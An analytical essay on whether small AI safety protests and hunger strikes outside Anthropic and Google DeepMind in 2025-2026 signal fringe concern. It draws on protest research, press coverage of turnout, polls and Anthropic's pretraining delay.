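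Sympathetic bystanders are the most likely to respond. Bugden (2020) surveyed 1,421 Americans and found that peaceful climate marches increased support for the movement among Democrats and independents, while civil disobedience did so only among Democrats. These effects appeared only among people who were most certain that humans are changing the climate. *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* reports that people's impressions and memories of the same protest can differ by party, so an opponent may not see the same sacrifice that a supporter does.

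Wouters likewise expects protests to make an issue more salient and activate people who already agree, more than to change opinions. For AI, those people would be vaguely worried about the technology but rarely think about it. A hunger strike could persuade some of them that the worry deserves more attention, especially if they can identify with the person fasting.

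## How do journalists report a small turnout?

Most people who form an opinion of a small protest never see it, so they learn about the turnout from journalists. A journalist can treat a small crowd as evidence against a cause by ignoring the protest because so few people came, or by covering it and telling readers that the low turnout shows weak support. There is better evidence that journalists do the first.

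### Deciding whether to cover a protest

Wouters (2013) found that television news covered only about 11 per cent of demonstrations in Brussels, and that size mattered most in which ones it covered. Symbolic or disruptive action also helped. American newspapers are selective too. The National Study of Protest Events (NSPE) used a survey to find protests and compared them with 978 that four large newspapers had reported in the same period. The protests in the two groups differed enormously in size.

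Large protests may get more coverage for other reasons, such as better press officers. Cristancho and Wouters avoided this problem in *Protesters at the news gates* (2022) by running an experiment with 78 Spanish journalists. They adapted the invented asylum march that Wouters and Walgrave had shown to Belgian politicians, setting it in Madrid and again varying Tilly's four qualities. Each journalist read one version as a short news story and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to cover the march. The journalists were more interested in a march of 5,000 that beat expectations than in one of 500 that fell short. They also preferred marchers with conflicting demands, whereas the politicians had preferred unity. Commitment, which again meant repeated marches, made no clear difference.

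The same journalists then chose two of four stories for the next day's front page. The stories were the march, regional finances, labour reform and Spain's part in the war in Yemen. This time, only commitment, of the four qualities, significantly improved the march's chances. Persistence may therefore help a small group get onto the front page, but only if an editor has already decided that the protest is news.

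With so few journalists, the experiment could detect only large effects. About half of them saw the high version of each quality, so a quality would have had to raise the rating by roughly 1.2 points, or the share choosing the march for the front page by about 22 percentage points, to be distinguishable from chance. Commitment could have made coverage noticeably more likely without the experiment detecting it. The sample was also too small to test whether commitment matters more when few people come. Cristancho and Wouters think it might, and give the example of a few activists who protect trees by chaining themselves to them.

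They also suggest that journalists care about size because a large crowd implies that many people share the grievance, which makes it more relevant to readers. This is roughly the reverse of inferring from a small crowd that a view is fringe. But an editor might also prefer a large march because it closed the city centre or because more readers were there. Whatever the reason, journalists are probably more likely to ignore a protest of two dozen people than to cover it dismissively.

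### Reporting the number

In *Less than expected?*, Wouters and Van Camp (2017) studied 428 demonstrations in Brussels between 2003 and 2010, comparing the turnout reported on national television with the police count and the number the organisers had expected. Journalists usually stated the turnout as a fact and presented it as disputed only 10 per cent of the time. They did not systematically underestimate crowds or simply repeat the police figure. They paid more attention to turnout when the demonstration was large or led the bulletin, and when the police and organisers' figures were further apart.

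These results count against one version of the "protest paradigm", the theory that news coverage routinely belittles protesters. If journalists wanted to use turnout to make protests look marginal, they would probably report low figures and dwell on small crowds. Wouters and Van Camp found little sign of either and concluded that journalists mostly follow ordinary newsroom routines.

A single figure can still hide considerable uncertainty. *News and Geolocated Social Media Accurately Measure Protest Size Variation* (Sobolev, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites Wouters and Van Camp's finding that police and organisers agreed on the size of a protest only 21.7 per cent of the time. Viewers must often have heard one number without learning that there was another.

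Sobolev and colleagues also tested the accuracy of news counts of the Women's March of 21 January 2017, when Americans held more than 900 protests. They compared the counts with location data from the phones of over ten million people. After adjusting for each city's population, the news figure was within half a standard deviation of the phone estimate in 52 per cent of cities, and within one standard deviation in 82 per cent. News counts were therefore a fairly good guide to which cities had relatively large protests, though the phone data covered only a sample of people and couldn't establish how many attended any protest.

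News counts tended to be too high for small protests and too low for large ones. Some of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because when two measures both contain random errors, the cases with the lowest scores on one will usually have less extreme scores on the other.

A reporter can easily count two dozen people, so the choice of words may matter more than the accuracy of the count. "About two dozen" and "dozens" are both fair descriptions of 24 people, but a reader could take "dozens" to mean 80.

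Some reports give no number. ACLED (2023), which collects data on conflict and protest around the world, says that news reports often omit the size of demonstrations. According to the *Supplementary Materials* to Sobolev and colleagues' study, "no report" is the most common entry for size in ACLED's protest data. By contrast, the Belgian television items that Wouters and Walgrave studied usually gave a figure. This may be because national television covers more of the protests where size is part of the story.

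### When a crowd disappoints

Reporters come closest to treating turnout as evidence about a cause when they write that fewer people came than expected. Readers can easily conclude that the organisers overestimated their support. *Debating Empirical Questions on the Internet*, which examines online arguments about the size of two rallies in 2010, explains that such disputes become heated because people assume a small turnout means a cause lacks broad appeal.

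Reports that compare turnout with expectations can get the expectations wrong. On 26 October 2002, opponents of a war with Iraq marched in Washington. The New York Times reported that "thousands" had come, fewer than the organisers had said they hoped for. According to the American Journalism Review, Brian Becker, one of the organisers, called the newspaper to complain. The comparison with the organisers' hopes bothered him more than the word "thousands". He said the turnout was double what they had expected.

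The original report had presented the march as a disappointment. The Times published a longer article on 30 October. According to FAIR, a media watchdog, it gave a police estimate of 100,000 and an organisers' estimate of 200,000, and said that the organisers had taken out permits for only 20,000. Measured against the permits, the march was a success, with five or ten times as many people as they covered. Becker's remark implies that 50,000 or 100,000 were expected, depending on whose count is right.

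An AI safety group that announces a target gives reporters a standard for judging the turnout. If it doesn't announce one, a reporter may compare the turnout with the group's last march instead. A small group may also find it harder than Becker did to get a second article, because it can't point to a police estimate of 100,000.

### Headcounts and day counts at AI protests

Three reports from autumn 2026 illustrate this for AI protests, all of them in San Francisco. KQED covered the October rally outside OpenAI. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) covered a protest on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) covered Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside the company's headquarters. Three articles are too few to establish a pattern, and they exclude protests that editors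 chose to ignore.

| Report | Number in the headline | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| KQED, 20 October | None | "About two dozen" in the second paragraph |
| Katsuyama, 19 November | None | None in the headline or summary |
| TechSpot, 27 November | Third day of the hunger strike | A second faster, mentioned well down the article |

KQED's opening paragraphs report the size of the rally without treating it as evidence for or against the cause. KQED describes a nationwide walkout in the first paragraph, gives the headcount of two dozen in the second, and says in the third that the protesters were joining others across 50 cities and campuses. A reader who might mistake two dozen people for the whole movement sees a larger number one sentence later.

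TechSpot's headline gave the number of days rather than the number of people fasting, which was two. The line below it said that Callender might go without food for 40 days or more. The article mentioned the second faster, Sky Parker, only after listing all eight conditions under which Callender would stop.

So the sacrifice of fasting did give this reporter a number other than the headcount to lead with. But the reports on protests where nobody fasted also led with something else. KQED led with the national walkout, and Katsuyama led with the stock-market debut. Torrez's report on the September rally, which drew about two dozen people outside the Dreamforce technology conference, put Dreamforce in the headline. A small group may get much the same benefit by choosing the right day and place.

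A day count has one advantage over these alternatives, which is that it rises even if nobody else joins. If 24 people picket an office every day for two weeks, the headcount is still 24, but a hunger striker's day count goes up every morning, which gives a reporter who ignored the first day a reason to write about the tenth. The Spanish journalists' preference for persistent protesters on the front page fits this idea, though the protesters in that case repeated a march rather than going on hunger strike.

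Counting days also avoids a comparison with an expected crowd, since few readers expect a crowd at a hunger strike. But it leads them to expect a certain duration. Because Callender mentioned 40 days, a 15-day fast could seem to fall short, even though most people would find it very hard.

### Does the story become one about an odd person?

A day count also draws attention to the person fasting. Wouters (2015) found that Belgian television coverage of protests was mostly about the issue and seldom used individuals to illustrate it. Coverage focused more on the event itself when the protest was disruptive or the group had low standing. With a lone hunger striker, a reporter can hardly avoid writing about an individual, and readers may think about that person's character instead of AI.

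TechSpot's wry article shows some of this risk, because some readers will remember the strange list of conditions for ending the protest better than the protest's argument. The conditions ranged from a warning label on Anthropic's products to a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours. The reporter, Rob Thubron, remarked that stopping for such a collapse or for failing health "both sound pretty sensible".

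But Thubron began by writing that many people were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at making further improvements, and called their concerns understandable. Thubron also noted that Anthropic had warned investors in its own prospectus that AI could kill everyone. The article treated the hunger strike as unusual but the fear behind it as common, rather than inferring from the small turnout that the fear was fringe.

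Journalists may be more likely to leave out protesters' message when a protest is disruptive than when it involves sacrifice. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* examined press coverage of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for blocking roads. The coverage was mostly negative and mainly about unrest and law and order. Only about 14 per cent of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of its main demand, although the figure rose to just over a third in August 2023. TechSpot spent several paragraphs on what Callender wanted and why. But one article can't be compared fairly with coverage of a long campaign, and a hunger strike lasting weeks might attract more stories about the striker's health than about AI.

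The labels that reporters give protesters can also affect what readers infer from a small crowd. TechSpot called Callender an "activist" in its headline, and KQED used the same word for the people at the October rally. The word suggests someone who protests regularly, and the leader in Lohmann's model subtracts such people from the turnout. Katsuyama's summary instead described "AI researchers and community members", which suggests that some of the protesters had technical knowledge and others were ordinary residents. Hunger strikers can get the more flattering kind of label too. TechSpot described Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, as a former AI safety researcher.

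"Doomer", a nickname for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, is more damaging because it can lead readers to attribute the protest to a gloomy temperament. The word doesn't appear in any of the three headlines or summaries. That is only weak evidence that reporters avoid it, since the outlets, two local broadcasters and a technology site, may be more restrained than opinion columnists. To find out whether protesters who make sacrifices are more likely to be given such labels, researchers would have to compare how the same outlets described hunger strikers and marchers across many protests.

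## What have hunger strikes and arrests by a few people achieved?

Researchers learn of most hunger strikes from the press, so editors' choices also affect the evidence on whether such strikes work. *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) studied strikes between 1906 and 2004 using the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. It found that hunger strikes were typically small, brief and relatively successful against the state. A handful of participants is therefore normal for a hunger strike, though it would be a poor turnout for a march. The tactic appealed to powerless people with few political opportunities, and it mattered partly because it mobilised third parties.

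The finding about success is less secure. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) used medical records instead of news reports and found 292 hunger strikes in one American state's prisons in less than eleven years. Of these, 71 per cent lasted three days or less, and international newspapers would probably not have reported them. If editors also prefer strikes that win something, news archives will exaggerate the success rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes succeed, and that newspapers report half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures. A researcher will then find 50 successes and 45 failures, and put the success rate at 53 per cent instead of 10. The bias could also run the other way, because a prison that gives in on the second day may end a strike before any reporter hears of it.

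Hagesæter's master's thesis, *Achieving justice by starvation*, also relied on media reports. It sorted hunger strikes by whether they ended in concession, surrender, death or force. Strikers were slightly more likely to win concessions in non-democracies than in democracies. If that isn't a quirk of press coverage, hunger strikes don't depend on threatening politicians with lost votes, which matters for people who fast against a company.

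### Jailers, lawmakers and companies

Many of the best-known hunger strikers were prisoners. *Hunger strike*, from the activist handbook Beautiful Trouble, quotes a description of their leverage in which the authorities must choose "between letting you die, and letting you go". An AI company doesn't face this choice, because the person fasting outside can leave at any time. Few people would blame the company for a death as readily as they would blame a prison.

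Officials can also end a strike by conceding much less than the strikers demand. In 2013, prisoners in California suspended their third hunger strike in about two years after two state lawmakers promised public hearings on some of their demands, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013). A hearing doesn't commit anyone to a policy, but it gives the strikers a result and the lawmakers a respectable way to respond.

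Protesters have also fasted against companies before. Waging Nonviolence's *The power of the fast from Guantanamo to PNC Bank* (2013) describes a 40-day fast by Earth Quaker Action Team, which opposed mountaintop coal mining. The group encouraged members to fast for a day, so it could keep the protest going for weeks without asking everyone to fast the whole time.

To judge whether fasting works, researchers also need to know what happens when people make the same demands without fasting. The research outline *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923* proposes comparing strikers with fellow prisoners who chose not to strike. For AI protests, a similar comparison is the March 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts called for a pause in AI development. The companies carried on. If a fast doesn't stop them either, the reason may be that the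 demand is hard to win rather than that fasting is a weak tactic.

### Three fasts in September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain why he thought he had the right to risk people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and said he would fast until Amodei agreed. He stopped after 30 days. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic never responded.

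Reichstadter had fasted before, for 14 days in 2022, to pressure the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Later that year he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Anyone who knew this would learn less from his AI fast about how alarming AI is compared with other causes, because he had already shown that he would suffer for several. But he fasted more than twice as long over AI as over the climate, which may be a sign that he thought AI was more urgent.

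A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started fasting outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They asked for much less than he did. They wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. The San Francisco march of July 2026 later asked every major laboratory for much the same promise.

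Trazzi fainted and, on the advice of two doctors, ended his hunger strike on 11 September. Sheremet continued, but had also stopped by the time Reichstadter did. DeepMind didn't respond, even though the statement the strikers wanted would have committed it to nothing unless its rivals agreed. One critic thought such an agreement so unlikely without government pressure that the statement would only have made DeepMind's position clearer, and suggested asking the company to call on the US government to stop everyone.

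### City Hall, a blocked door and eight conditions

In 2026 Reichstadter fasted again, this time at San Francisco City Hall, directing his protest at elected officials instead of the company managers he had addressed the year before. A city can't halt AI training on its own, but its politicians can offer a hearing, as the California lawmakers did.

Reichstadter was back at Anthropic on 19 November, when the company's shares began trading despite a protest outside its headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated and that by mid-afternoon police had handcuffed at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Most of the crowd had left by then. Those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as police dragged one protester away, and officers then formed a wall in front of the entrance.

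Arrests can give protesters a second audience in court. Reichstadter and another member of Stop AI faced trial after blocking OpenAI's doors in February 2025. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage at a public event and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to appear, which made national headlines. Stop AI said ordinary jurors would hear about the threat of extinction for the first time. Jurors have to listen to evidence for longer than most passers-by would, but they must decide whether the defendants broke the law, not whether AI is dangerous.

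Four days after the arrests at Anthropic, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began his fast against recursive self-improvement outside the same building. TechSpot lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his protest:

| Who or what would have to change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products |
| Anthropic | Halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty |
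| National governments | Ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training |
| California or the federal government | Uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement at home |
| Callender's plans | He decides his time would be better spent on something else |
| Research | Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions |
| Civil infrastructure | Collapses for more than 72 hours |
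| Callender's health | Deteriorates past limits he has set |

Half of the conditions involve no concession by a company or government. The health limit is sensible, but Anthropic can infer from it that the fast will probably end without the company having to act. Callender's best hope of a concession was the warning label, a much smaller concession than the other three. It would have required Anthropic to tell customers what it had already told investors in its prospectus.

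Sky Parker joined Callender's fast for a planned four days. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) describes several supporters sitting with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. He was on his tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

### From press coverage to changes in conduct

Media attention was the easiest result to get. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the fasts of 2025, and *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) also lists The Telegraph and Sky News. Fasts don't always get such coverage. In September 2013, an activist who had fasted for over 75 days underwent force-feeding in front of the White House to show what prisoners at Guantánamo Bay endured, and few national media outlets reported it. The AI fasters may have benefited from novelty and from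 the press's interest in counting the days.

The fasters themselves also report some support from staff. Trazzi says that DeepMind employees supported the London fast internally. According to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), Callender says he spoke to several Anthropic employees, and to people he took to be connected with the investment firm a16z, and that they were sympathetic. But employees who thought the protest foolish probably walked past without saying so, and most people would be kind to someone who hadn't eaten for days.

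Executives have given the fasters even less. Reichstadter asked only for a meeting in return for ending his fast, and a busy chief executive could have spared 20 minutes. Amodei apparently didn't, which suggests that he felt little pressure from the fast or worried about encouraging others. Callender's plans show why a company might worry about that, since he intended to take his demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed to the warning. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked about his protest.

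No company is known to have changed its conduct because of a hunger strike. Only one event, on the eighth day of Callender's fast, might look like an exception.

### The training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he gave two reasons for the delay: to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

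Only the timing connects the delay to Callender, and it is weak evidence. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, but Amodei had already called for slower AI development in September, more than two months before the fast began. A long fast is also likely to coincide with an announcement by chance. If a company announced safety measures at random about once a month, a 40-day fast would have a 74 per cent chance of overlapping with at least one.

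Anthropic was also under pressure from people with far more standing than a lone hunger striker. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in response to the stock market listing, accused the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Even if outside pressure caused the delay, anyone crediting the fast would have to explain why it mattered more than this statement or the growing calls in Washington for restrictions on AI.

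The delay didn't meet any of Callender's conditions either. In the same announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The measure closest to Callender's cause was an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An internal message or an employee's account could still show that the fast influenced someone, but neither has come to light.

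Observers also had to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, as they do with protesters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power on later stages of training. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's response, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

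### Was there anyone to persuade?

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI, argued about Reichstadter's fast on an online forum while it was going on. One critic said a hunger strike can work as an extreme signal, where the striker's sacrifice attracts public attention and changes minds, or it can force its target to act. The critic ruled out forcing Anthropic to act, because Reichstadter had no leverage over it, and thought public attention was very unlikely to follow, because the public cared little about AI safety and Anthropic wasn't the best-known company to protest against. The critic expected the fast to reach only people who already agreed, and thought it might mainly show loyalty to other radicals in the movement. If the fast did get attention, the critic feared it would tempt others to harm themselves, and so wanted the forum's moderators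 to step in.

So far, the critic has been right about leverage but too pessimistic about coverage. The claim that AI safety was far from public attention was also badly outdated by late 2026, as the audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows. A fast that reached few new people in 2025 might have reached many more a year later. But nobody has measured whether the coverage changed readers' minds, so the fasts may have impressed mostly people who were already worried.

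Loyalty clearly played some part in the fasts. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi said he was there in support of Reichstadter, and Parker fasted in solidarity with Callender. Loyalty weakens the evidence that each additional faster provides, but the fasts can still be useful as signals to outsiders. Todd Andrews, who joined a hunger strike at Mountjoy prison in Dublin in April 1920, later wrote that the wish to show solidarity with comrades was so strong "as to amount to an order". Yet that strike succeeded, according to Century Ireland, a history site of the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

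Another participant replied that effective altruists were much too quick to dismiss hunger strikes. The participant had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and put the chance that such protests work at about 90 per cent, although many people in the community assumed they didn't. The participant remained very uncertain about hunger strikes, which might be too different for that evidence to apply. The reply is a fair criticism of overconfidence, but it gives little reason to think that hunger strikes work. People who underestimate large protests may also underestimate hunger strikes, or they may judge hunger strikes more accurately.

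A third objection concerned who decides to fast. One commenter wanted a strong presumption that people who choose to risk their lives for a cause have miscalculated, especially when others who share their values disagree. This presumption has a statistical basis. If 1,000 worried people each estimate, with random errors, how much good a fast would do, the person who goes ahead will usually be one whose estimate was too high. Asking several sceptical friends first would reduce the problem, but only if their disagreement could change the decision.

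### What a company has to lose

A hunger strike may make an elected official wonder how many voters share the striker's concern. Anthropic doesn't need votes, but it does need researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, which reproduced Reichstadter's statement, gave this as a reason to protest there rather than at a more reckless company. Many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance could start arguments inside. The commenter believed that these employees and Amazon, an investor, had been the two main influences on Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

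Losing a few people matters more to a company than to a politician. If a laboratory had 300 researchers who were uneasy about their work, each with a 10 per cent chance of leaving within a year, and a fast raised that chance to 12 per cent, the laboratory would lose six more researchers on average, perhaps including some it couldn't replace. Losing six votes would hardly ever matter to a member of Congress with 760,000 constituents. Employees also see more of the protest than voters do. Someone who came to the office every working day in September 2025 would have passed Reichstadter about 20 times, whereas a voter might have read one article.

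Amodei's account of how companies change supports part of this argument. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. By the same logic, a fast could affect Anthropic if recruits cited it when turning down its job offers, though none are known to have done so.

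Sympathetic staff can still fail to change a company's course. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes warning senior managers about a military contract. The managers largely ignored the warnings, Google signed, and the employee left. Hagesæter found that coalition governments were more willing than others to make concessions to hunger strikers. A company with divided staff is different, because a coalition partner can bring down a government, while an unhappy researcher can usually only argue or resign.

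Employees may also learn less from a fast than the public does. They already know that some people fear AI, and many share that fear. Anthropic's staff can agree with a hunger striker's warning and conclude that careful people like themselves should stay. A fast would be more likely to sway employees who had never seriously asked whether their work was acceptable. Such employees may be more common at companies with less interest in safety, but managers there may feel less pressure to listen to them.

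Publicity gives a company another reason to care. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go beyond 40 days. A company that advertises its concern for safety has more to lose from such stories than one that doesn't. This may explain why two of the three hunger strikes at AI companies took place outside Anthropic, but it also means that the most painful protests are aimed at the most cautious companies.

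### Risks to health and of escalation

A fast puts more pressure on its target as it becomes more dangerous. A hunger striker's health can take weeks or months to deteriorate gravely, according to USC Dornsife's *Inmates’ hunger strikes take powerful stands against injustice*, and allies can use that time to campaign. But Trazzi fainted within about a week, so a healthy volunteer can't count on having that long. Eating again too quickly after a long fast can also be fatal.

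Hunger strikes can be made safer. Earth Quaker Action Team's members divided the days of their fast among themselves, and *Prison hunger strikes in Palestine* advises strikers to leave longer gaps between strikes, which may increase public support, and to make clear that death is never the aim. A one-day fast shows less commitment than a 30-day fast, but for a movement that wants to look larger than a handful of people, 30 people fasting for a day each may be more useful than one person fasting for a month. One-day fasts would also meet the objection about imitation, because they are much less dangerous to copy.

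Reichstadter's tactics haven't become steadily more drastic. He blocked doors in February 2025, fasted in September and again in 2026, and then went back to blocking doors. In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, who had founded Stop AI with Reichstadter, hit the group's new leader during a dispute over money. According to the leader, Kirchner said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but Stop AI expelled him and he disappeared. A member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI laboratories, and OpenAI locked down its offices, though members said they knew of no specific threat.

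Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI and Stop AI faced renewed scrutiny after an attack on Altman in April 2026, because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's online forum. The suspect had also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

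Such episodes are especially damaging to protests aimed at employees. Security guards can't easily tell whether a protester is peaceful or might return with a weapon, and staff who feel threatened are unlikely to stop and talk. Peaceful protesters may therefore have to reassure the people they are accusing. At a vigil at San Francisco City Hall in late 2025, Stop AI's members prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies.

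## Does a small crowd show that concern about AI is fringe?

Officials can use polls, rather than the size of a protest, to learn how many people worry about AI. But a person can worry about AI without wanting it slowed down, and can want it slowed down without caring enough to vote or march over it. Polls on these questions give very different impressions of how much support the protesters have.

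### What polls found in 2026

Concern about AI is common. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question was easy to agree with because it asked only about a potential threat, but 38 per cent chose "very concerned", the strongest answer.

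Many of these people have a different main fear from the protesters. When the same poll asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. AI safety groups mostly warn about AI that nobody can control, which is the bigger worry for about a third of the public.

Most Americans also want slower development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said this in an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In March, the polling company Ipsos found that 66 per cent thought development needed to slow down, according to Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that later became a partner in the October walkout. An Ipsos poll also found that over 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats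 held this view, according to AI Directory, a website that summarises AI news.

Fewer people prefer to stop AI development, which is what the protesters ask for. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47 per cent chose to slow down. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The gap may partly reflect differences in date and wording, but people who would accept a pause may also choose "slow down" when a poll offers both. These results suggest that about three in ten Americans prefer a stop and many more would tolerate one.

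However, few voters treat AI as their top priority. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 2,779 registered voters in July to name the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29 per cent. AI did not reach the 4 per cent needed to appear in the published list.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after that survey, and warnings followed, but AI still seems to have decided few votes in November. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Adam Mills (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the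 state of democracy.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports a Blue Rose Research poll in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. But none of those three made the published list in July either, so AI could outrank them and still be far behind the cost of living.

### Why a worried public produces small crowds

In a hypothetical city of 700,000 adults where 73 per cent are concerned about AI, about 511,000 people are concerned. If AI is the most important issue for 1 per cent of adults, or 7,000 people, perhaps one in ten of them hears about a weekday rally in time, and one in 30 of those who hear is both free and willing to go. The crowd is then 23 people, about the size of the October rally in San Francisco.

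In this example, the crowd would be the same size if only 40 per cent of the city were concerned about AI, provided that the same 7,000 people considered it the most important issue. If that group grew to 5 per cent of adults, about 117 people would come, even if nobody changed their mind about the technology. So turnout depends much more on how many people consider AI the most important issue than on how many are worried about it. It also depends on publicity. If one in 50 people heard about the rally instead of one in ten, only about five would come.

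This changes what an official should infer from a poor turnout. In the earlier example, the failed march cut the official's estimate of the probability of broad concern from 50 to 10 per cent, assuming a 0.1 probability of so small a crowd if concern were broad. An official who knows that AI is a low priority for most worried people should use a higher figure. With 0.8, the estimate falls only to 46 per cent. An official who had read the polls would also be unlikely to start as low as 50 per cent. If the official started at 95 per cent and used 0.8, the failed march would lower the estimate to 94 per cent.

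One reason people don't act on their concern about AI is that they often expect it to harm someone else. In TechSpot's report on a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, the business professor Tamilla Triantoro says Americans worry more about AI's effect on the labour market than on their own jobs. Only 30 per cent of employed people were concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs can tell a pollster they are worried about AI and still see no need to protest.

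Voters may also lack a way to act on the issue in an election. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 21 to 33 per cent on the other eleven issues in the survey. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI has to choose between them on something else, so the 1 per cent figure may partly reflect what the parties offered.

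### Signatures, companies and worried staff

Officials can also look at who has signed a warning. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people have signed it. Signing takes less than a minute, so the total mostly confirms what polls already show. Signatories also come from many countries, so a member of Congress can't tell how many are constituents.

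Some of the individual names are better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, put their professional reputations behind the demand by signing. An official can infer from their support that some people who understand the technology share the fear, but not how many voters do.

Joining a campaign takes slightly more effort than signing a statement. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026. The group's director, Joseph Miller, attributed the increase to Coxon's warning. The increase shows how quickly people who are already uneasy can start to pay attention, though most of them may never do more than sign up.

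AI companies also issue warnings. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought such an agreement unlikely. The call therefore committed the company to very little. In February, Anthropic had also dropped a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a week before the call, and some observers suspected it of trying to excite investors. Even so, a politician can hardly dismiss a worry as fringe when a leading developer expresses it publicly.

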